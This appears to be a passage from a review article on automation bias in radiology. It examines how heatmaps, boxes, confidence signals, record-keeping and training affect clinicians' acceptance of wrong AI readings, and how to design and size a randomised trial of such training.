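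Practice could explain much of that fall. The heatmaps always came last, and by then the radiologists had read the same 200 mammograms twice. They had also spent a session with software that gave altered advice in 30% of cases, which is a mild form of error-exposure training. A month's break may make people forget particular images without restoring their trust in the software. To separate the effects of heatmaps and practice, the researchers would have needed a group that used the plain AI again in the third session.

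In cases with unaltered advice, the radiologists' accuracy rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. This suggests that they had not simply started to ignore the software, although practice can also improve accuracy.

The researchers' adjusted analysis suggests a smaller benefit than the raw counts do. The adjusted odds ratio for following wrong advice that came first is 0.56, which corresponds to a fall from 36% to about 24%, compared with 18% in the raw data.

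The alterations may also have made the heatmaps look more useful than they are. If the heatmaps still came from the software's original analysis, some may have contradicted the altered advice. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap and the advice come from the same faulty analysis, so the reviewer may see no contradiction.

A larger experiment from 2024 shows that an explanation can speed up agreement. According to RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. Some saw a "local" explanation, a box around the suspicious area. Others saw a "global" explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

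| AI advice | Accuracy, local | Accuracy, global | Seconds spent on the advice, local | Seconds spent on the advice, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 | 23.5 |

The physicians spent about four seconds less on advice that came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, and aligned their diagnosis with it more quickly. The researchers call this "simple trust". The box also made the physicians more accurate when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the 2.5-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, so the experiment shows that boxes shortened the physicians' checking but not that they caused more errors.

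This does not directly contradict Pesapane's result, because everyone in the 2024 experiment saw an explanation of some kind, while his radiologists first had none and then had heatmaps. The boxes in the 2024 experiment were also prepared by expert radiologists, even for wrong diagnoses, and a neat box may be more persuasive than a blurred patch of colour. Pesapane warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and that it can make an error more convincing.

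Other studies have found small or uneven benefits. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. Some changed their decisions because of the explanations, and 31% of those changes were wrong. If every change turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, the 0.8-point gain from adding heatmaps means that they changed only about 2% of decisions.

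Radiologists in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% for those given explanations with the AI's output and 79.1% for those who saw the output alone. But both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, the explanations raised specificity from about 68% to 77% but did not help radiologists find more lesions. Explanations of this kind may therefore help reviewers dismiss false alarms more than notice what the AI missed.

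### Results on file and boxes on the image

Reviewers may also follow the AI because they fear having to justify disagreeing with it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested whether this fear depends on what happens to the AI reading afterwards. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

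The radiologists worked without AI in the first session. In the others, the researchers gave them invented AI results, 12 of which were wrong. In one session they told the radiologists that the results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session the results stayed on file, and a box marked the suspicious area on every X-ray with an abnormal AI result.

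| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | False alarms when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the results reduced false alarms significantly (p = 0.03), but the reduction in missed cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Some radiologists did the "deleted" session first and others the "kept" session, so practice is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers analysed only five radiologists and eight X-rays with false alarms, or 40 readings per session, so a difference of 5.5 points is about two readings.

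The result for boxes is harder to interpret. The radiologists missed fewer cancers in the last session (p = 0.04), but the supposed AI had labeled those X-rays normal, so they had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved effort on other images and left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice is at least as plausible an explanation, since the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time. The difference is also only two or three readings out of 20.

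Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias may decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions. Keeping the AI reading on file could increase the bias if it makes users feel accountable mainly for disagreeing with the software.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this worry is reasonable. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes one in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Grayson Baird of Brown University, one of the researchers, describes the incentive by saying, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be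 used against you."

An unaided first reading may thus protect the radiologist legally, even if it does little for the patient. But the AI was right in this hypothetical case. According to AJMC's (2026) report on the experiment, it is unknown whether a second reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Telling jurors how often the software errs may help in that situation. In an earlier experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Only a third did so after learning the false omission rate, the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong. Hospitals could keep these figures to defend radiologists who reasonably overrule the software, as well as those who follow it.

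Deleting AI results would make this harder and would prevent a department from finding out later which cancers the software missed and which reviewers followed it. Pesapane recommends writing one line about every disagreement with the AI, so that after a year the department can see from the notes where the software fails locally. A department that wants this information has to accept some of the pressure that comes with keeping a record.

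### Confidence signals

A confidence signal indicates how far the reviewer should trust a particular AI reading. It should help if the software reports lower confidence when it is wrong and the reviewer responds to that, but neither is certain. In the biopsy study by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, some pathologists followed wrong readings despite a low confidence score.

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified lesions on 200 cropped mammogram images as benign or malignant. A heatmap alone did not improve their performance, but a heatmap shown with the AI's certainty improved it slightly. Their willingness to change an answer depended most on the certainty they saw, so a system that shows high certainty in wrong answers could do considerable harm.

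Manisha Bahl of Harvard Medical School and colleagues presented a simpler signal at RSNA's conference in December 2026. Their system sorts mammograms into three zones. The AI's positive predictions are supposed to be reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and its negative predictions in the "rule-out" zone. In the "uncertain" zone, the system advises radiologists to rely on their own assessment.

Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 95% with this system (93% elsewhere in the article), compared with 73.3% for standard AI and 61.7% for unassisted reading. Negative predictive value, the share of "normal" results that are correct, was 94.6% with this system, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% with unassisted reading.

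Some radiologists must have taken part, since the comparison includes unassisted reading and Bahl calls for larger reader studies. But it is unclear whether the 95% applies to radiologists who used the zones or to the system's own classifications. Neither figure measures what radiologists do when the system confidently puts a cancer in the rule-out zone, the situation most likely to cause over-reliance.

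Negative predictive values around 70% are possible only if cancer was very common among the test cases. By comparison, in a screening population where 0.4% of women have cancer, someone who called every mammogram normal would have a negative predictive value of 99.6%. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly from unassisted reading, so part of the higher sensitivity could come from a lower threshold for calling mammograms abnormal.

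A system like this adds little time to each case a reviewer reads, but the hospital has to check that the zones are reliable on its own patients and equipment, and repeat this check after each software update.

### Comparison with training

The fairest comparison is between studies that measured how often people accepted a wrong output. Nobody seems to have measured this with and without perceptual training, or with and without the AI-literacy course in Pakistan. This leaves error-exposure training in the simulated spacecraft:

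| Change | Participants | Accepted without it | Accepted with it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms during training | Engineering students | 80% | 18% | Separate groups |
| One early wrong diagnosis | Engineering students | 20% | 5% | Separate groups |
| Heatmaps | Six radiologists | 35% | 17.5% | Same people, heatmaps always last |
| Boxes (cancers the AI called normal) | Five radiologists | 33% | 21% | Same people, boxes always last |
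| AI results deleted (false alarms) | Five radiologists | 86% | 81% | Same people, order varied |

Error exposure had the largest effects, and practice can't explain them because they came from separate groups. But the students' displays gave clearer evidence of a mistake than a faint lesion does. The heatmap row also combines cases where radiologists followed wrong advice with cases where they changed a correct answer. These figures therefore don't show that an hour of training helps more than a better display.

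Some researchers have combined instruction about AI with changes to the display. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* paired two kinds of introductory tutorial with AI output for lung nodules, shown with or without explanations. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, radiologists who saw explained AI suggestions for 15 mammograms first watched a video about AI's strengths, its pitfalls or both, or watched no video. In 2026, the group that ran the AI-literacy trial also ran a randomised trial of nudges, which are prompts that steer a decision without restricting it, in 72 physicians. Because all the physicians had received AI training, the trial can measure the effect of adding nudges but not the effect of the training itself.

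None of these studies trained people's perception. Perceptual training combined with an unaided first reading seems especially worth testing, because a first answer protects the patient only if it is right. In the earlier worked example, a trained reader who saw the AI reading from the start found 60% of the cancers that the software called normal. If she answered first and never revised, she would find 86%, compared with 80% without the training. She would also recall about 14% of the healthy women whom the software had correctly cleared, instead of 3%, and would get no help from the AI with cancers she had missed. Real reviewers revise some of their answers, so their results would probably fall in between.

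Perceptual training could also complement a system with an uncertain zone. Reviewers have to rely on their own reading of the mammograms that the system puts in that zone, so a hospital could draw its practice cases from them. Reviewers could also practise on heatmaps from known software errors until they learned which ones to distrust, although these might look too much like the heatmaps from correct readings for anyone to learn the difference.

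## How to test a training programme

To find out whether training helps reviewers catch wrong AI readings, researchers could randomly assign reviewers to perceptual training, error-exposure training, both or neither. They would test everyone soon after training and again some months later, using images nobody had practised on. The hard part is collecting enough AI errors for the test and confirming that they are errors.

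### Four groups of reviewers

The two kinds of training overlap. A reviewer who is shown where the software missed a cancer learns something about the software, but also learns what such cancers look like. To separate the two, the error-exposure group could practise with AI errors on lesions that are obvious to anyone who looks. The perceptual training group would practise on subtle lesions and never see an AI reading.

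All four groups should spend the same amount of time. If each course takes two hours, the reviewers who take both spend four, so the other groups need another task to make up the time, such as reading ordinary images without feedback. Otherwise any advantage of the combined course could come from the extra practice.

A trial needs to randomise novices and experts separately and report their results separately, because an average could show a moderate benefit when students gained a lot and radiologists gained nothing. Trained reviewers may also pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, suggest randomising whole sites when people influence one another, though this usually takes more reviewers.

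### A test session

In a trial about screening, each reviewer could read 240 mammograms:

| | AI reading right | AI reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 40, marked | 20, not marked |
| Healthy women | 160, not marked | 20, marked |

At 25 seconds per mammogram, this takes 100 minutes. Everyone reads the set twice, once unaided and once with the AI. In the first session they read half of the mammograms unaided and half with the AI, and in the second they switch. This crossover design avoids the fixed order of the British eye-tracking study. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance for makers of detection software, recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that readers don't remember the images.

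Reviewers could instead answer each case unaided and revise their answer immediately after seeing the AI reading. The FDA warns that readers may report too little on the first pass, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI. It suggests randomly choosing some cases for unaided reading only, and telling the reader which ones only after they have answered. This design best suits departments where reviewers normally read each case before seeing the AI reading, since it doesn't match the work of reviewers who see the AI's outline from the start.

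The test is itself a kind of error-exposure training, since it shows even the untrained group 40 wrong AI readings. In the spacecraft simulation, students without error-exposure training caught up with the others after a single missed fault. Researchers can limit this learning by giving no feedback during the test and by leaving AI readings out of any test before the training. They should also compare the groups on the first few wrong AI readings, before the untrained reviewers have had much chance to learn.

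### The outcomes

| Outcome | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity without the AI, and the d′ and c they imply |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI readings accepted, as a share of all wrong AI readings |
| Under-reliance | Right AI readings rejected, as a share of all right AI readings |
| Loss caused by a wrong AI reading | Unaided accuracy minus accuracy with the wrong AI reading, on the same images |

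A test of over-reliance needs separate figures for missed cancers and false alarms. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, asked four radiologists to check first opinions on 220 women's mammograms, some from an AI system and others from a colleague. Counted by breast and by reader, these opinions contained 394 false alarms and 52 missed cancers. The radiologists rejected 193 of the false alarms (49%) and found 20 of the missed cancers (38%). Because most of the errors were false alarms, a combined rate would mostly have described how the radiologists handled those.

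The loss is a better guide to whether reviewers defer less, but it is harder to measure. In the earlier worked example, perceptual training reduced the loss by four points. A trial needs about 14 times as many decisions to detect a change that small as to detect a 15-point change, and still more because the loss combines two measurements.

Over-reliance is therefore the more practical main outcome. When a reviewer catches a cancer that the software missed, the patient benefits whatever the reason for the catch. Researchers can then use the loss and the shift in c to look for an explanation, without expecting a firm answer.

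### Higher accuracy with the same over-reliance

Overall accuracy with the AI is a poor main outcome, because it mostly depends on what reviewers do when the AI is right. Suppose the software is right in 90% of cases and there are only two possible answers. Before training, reviewers accept 85% of its right readings and 40% of its wrong ones:

accuracy = 0.90 × 85% + 0.10 × 60% = 82.5%

After training, the clinicians accept 95% of the right readings and still accept 40% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises nine points to 91.5%, although they catch no more of the software's errors than before. Even if over-reliance, the share of wrong readings they accept, had risen to 60%, their accuracy would have increased to 89.5%. A course that cut over-reliance from 40% to 25% and changed nothing else would raise accuracy by only 1.5 points, which a trial could easily miss.

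The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, final accuracy was 80.8% when the first opinion came from the AI and 85.0% when it came from a colleague, mainly because this AI produced more false alarms. But when the first opinions were equally accurate, the radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the right answer if the opinion came from the AI. Accuracy alone would not have shown how sceptical they were of the AI.

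### How many reviewers

Suppose untrained reviewers accept 40% of wrong AI readings and the researchers want to detect a fall to 25%. They allow a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. If all decisions were independent, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 150 decisions

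The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power.

Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, because some reviewers defer to the AI much more than others. The usual correction multiplies the required number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of decisions per reviewer and r is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer. With 20 wrong AI readings per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs 435 decisions instead of 150, or about 22 reviewers.

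A correlation of 0.1 implies that about two-thirds of untrained reviewers have over-reliance rates between 25% and 55%. If their rates vary more and the correlation is 0.2, each group needs 36 reviewers. A pilot study can roughly estimate the correlation.

Giving each reviewer 40 wrong AI readings instead of 20 only reduces the number of reviewers needed from 22 to 19 per group, but it also makes the result depend less on which cases were chosen. The calculation of reviewer numbers ignores variation between cases. Training may help a lot with one missed cancer and not at all with another, and 20 cancers are a small sample of those that the software could miss. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants* shows that when participants all judge the same cases, adding more participants typically can't bring power close to 100%, and the maximum depends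 on the cases.

For example, suppose training reduces over-reliance by 15 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points across cancers. With 22 reviewers per group and 20 cancers, power drops from 80% to roughly 58%. Restoring 80% power would take about 72 reviewers per group, but doubling the number of cancers to 40 would reduce that to about 28. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes software that allows for variation among both readers and cases in studies of diagnostic accuracy.

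The trial needs 112 novices and 112 experts, with each set split into four groups of 28. Half as many would be enough if the two kinds of training don't affect each other, because the researchers could compare everyone who had perceptual training with everyone who didn't, and do the same for error exposure. But to show that each kind of training makes the other more effective, they would need about four times as many reviewers as they would to detect an average effect of the same size.

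These numbers are large for radiology, where the British eye-tracking study had only ten readers. National test schemes may be the most realistic place to recruit, since 317 readers completed one optional PERFORMS set.

### Collecting enough errors

The test set must be enriched, meaning that it contains far more cancers and AI errors than ordinary work does. Otherwise, it would include too few cancers that the software missed. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 examinations, software that misses 10% of cancers will miss 0.6 per 1,000. Researchers would need about 33,000 examinations to find 20 such misses, and a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would take almost seven years to encounter them. False marks are much easier to find. If the software's specificity is 90%, about 200 examinations will contain 20.

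The FDA accepts enrichment with diseased or difficult cases but recommends against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. This makes sense when a manufacturer wants to show that a product works, because the choice of cases could decide the result. Researchers testing a training programme have to choose cases by the software's performance, but they should say so and shouldn't present accuracy on the test as an estimate of how the software performs in practice.

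Enrichment also changes what reviewers expect. A quarter of the women in the 240-mammogram test have cancer, and reviewers who notice this will probably recall more women than they do at work. The FDA calls the resulting error "context bias". Reviewers may also realise that the software misses a third of the cancers and stop trusting it. All four groups take the same test, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the benefit of training could be larger or smaller in routine screening.

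Whether AI helps can depend on the proportion of diseased cases. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration of an experiment led by Jeremy Wolfe, summarises earlier tests in which people judged whether arrays of coloured shapes were "bad", with a simulated AI as second reader. People did better with the AI than without it when half of the arrays were bad, but significantly worse with it when only 10% were. These were artificial tasks, and the registered experiment planned for only 12 observers, with no medical training required, so the exact figures may not apply to radiologists. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that findings from an enriched test will hold in screening.

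Researchers sometimes reweight their results to match the real disease rate. Sossavi and colleagues did this for a population in which 0.6% of women have cancer, and estimated that radiologists would recall 20.8% of women when the first opinion came from AI and 16.8% when it came from a human. Even the lower figure is well above the 9% to 11% recalled at the American centre that reviewed its recalls weekly. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases, but the radiologists still made their decisions in a test where cancer was much more common than in practice.

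Another approach is to tell readers beforehand what proportion of the lesions are malignant. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, researchers told readers it was about half. This stops some readers from working out the proportion sooner than others, but it doesn't make them behave as they would at work.

The most realistic way to test a programme is to hide test cases in ordinary work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study that secretly added 100 mammograms to a department's normal workflow, where about 1% of cases showed cancer. Fourteen radiologists saw about eight test cases each. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer.

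A training trial could do the same with cancers that the software missed. At one per 100 examinations, a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would see 20 of them in about five months. This rate is still about 17 times the natural rate in the example above, but much closer to it than the rate in a laboratory test. The department would need reviewers' general consent and a reliable way to keep the test reports out of patients' files. It may be practical to test a few reviewers from each group this way and the rest in a laboratory.

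### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

Every measure of reliance depends on knowing when the AI was wrong. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, found that their results changed considerably when they used a different reference diagnosis. In their study, 51 Hungarian school students aged 15 to 18 with no medical training looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once unaided and once with a deliberately imperfect AI system, 28 days apart.

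The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002) when their answers were scored against the labels in the public database that supplied the X-rays. Baltay and colleagues then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the X-rays again. This panel placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without the AI and 80.8% with it, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.178). Both scores are only slightly higher than the 77.8% a student would have got by diagnosing osteoarthritis every time, since the panel found it in 21 of the 27.

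The result doesn't show that the database was wrong or that the AI was useless. The panel members agreed poorly with one another (kappa = 0.18 on the full grading scale), and two secondary analyses still found a small benefit under their diagnoses. The choice of images mattered more than the new labels. On the same 27 X-rays, the benefit wasn't significant under the old labels either (p = 0.087), partly because there were fewer images. Most of the original benefit came from the 23 doubtful X-rays, where the AI, trained on labels from the same database, steered students towards the database's answer.

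The effect on over-reliance is more worrying for a trial of training. Baltay and colleagues report that over-reliance made up 15.6% of all decisions under the old labels and 7.8% under the new ones. As a share of the AI's wrong readings, it fell from 52% to 35%. This 17-point drop is larger than the 15-point effect in the sample-size calculation, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. About half of the drop came from leaving out the doubtful X-rays, and the rest from relabelling five of the others.

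In a randomised trial, the same reference diagnoses apply to every group, so mistakes in them won't necessarily favour trained reviewers. They can still make a real effect harder to detect. Suppose 20 cases are counted as AI errors, but the AI was right in 4 of them, and reviewers in every group accept 90% of those four readings. A true fall in over-reliance from 40% to 25% would then look like a fall from 50% to 38%. The trial would need about 39 reviewers per group instead of 22, even if training helped equally on every case.

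If the same experts provide both the feedback in training and the answers for the test, their mistakes favour the trained group, who could score higher by learning the experts' habits, including those mistakes. Where there are no biopsy or follow-up results, researchers need a separate panel to provide the test answers. The FDA adds that the panel should not include any of the readers being tested.

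Biopsy proves that a woman had cancer but not that it was visible on her mammogram. Specialists who know where each cancer was should therefore check the mammograms for a visible sign before the trial begins. If five of the 20 missed cancers showed no visible sign, training can't help with a quarter of the test.

### Months of working with AI

Between the first test and the second, reviewers will see many AI readings at work, and this may change how they respond to them. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes of this kind. They define four effects, each of which compares two people on the same day:

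| Effect | Person with more exposure to AI | Person with less |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Has always had AI | Has never had AI |
| Immediate | Sees AI for the first time today | Has never had AI |
| Habituation | Has always had AI | Sees AI for the first time today |
| Skilling | Always had AI until today, now works without it | Has never had AI |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and habituation. A negative skilling effect would be evidence of deskilling.

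Trials that randomly show or hide the AI for each case can underestimate habituation. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and long-term users become 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their over-reliance rises by 20 points, but their overall accuracy rises by 16 points, because they gain 18 points from the right readings and lose two from the wrong ones. Showing the AI in only half of each reviewer's cases halves their exposure to it. Under Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing automation bias, such a trial would detect only half of either change in the long run.

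They propose a "stepped double wedge" design instead. Some decision-makers always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. This lets researchers estimate all four effects, but it requires many decision-makers. In their simulations of growing automation bias, to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case did, the design needed more than about 175 decision-makers when habituation was strong and more than about 3,700 when it was weak.

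A training trial with four groups would rarely have the resources to do this as well. A simpler plan is to let everyone use the AI as usual between the two tests and record how many AI readings each person sees. The second test would show whether trained reviewers still catch more errors after months of mostly correct AI readings, though it couldn't show how much habituation had occurred.

Some participants will also drop out. In the knee study, 17 of the 68 students who enrolled missed the second session, which was only four weeks after the first. With similar losses, a trial that needs 112 reviewers at the second test would have to recruit about 150.

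### More than accepting or rejecting

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers focus too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Clinicians often follow only part of an AI suggestion, and many experiments give the AI a role it wouldn't have in a real clinic. A wrong suggestion may also lead a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also use AI in ways these measures don't capture, such as to explain a decision to a patient. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep the measures but recommend more realistic tests, such as having radiologists write their diagnoses in their own words.

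Their criticism applies least to breast screening, where the reviewer must choose between recall and routine screening. It matters more when the AI drafts a report. Suppose the draft wrongly says "no fracture", and the reviewer leaves that in but asks for another X-ray in a week. By a simple count, the reviewer has accepted an error, but the patient will probably get the right diagnosis a week late. In trials of such tasks, researchers should record what the reviewer would do next as well as the diagnosis. Clinicians who don't know which training the reviewer had could then judge whether the mistake would have harmed the patient.
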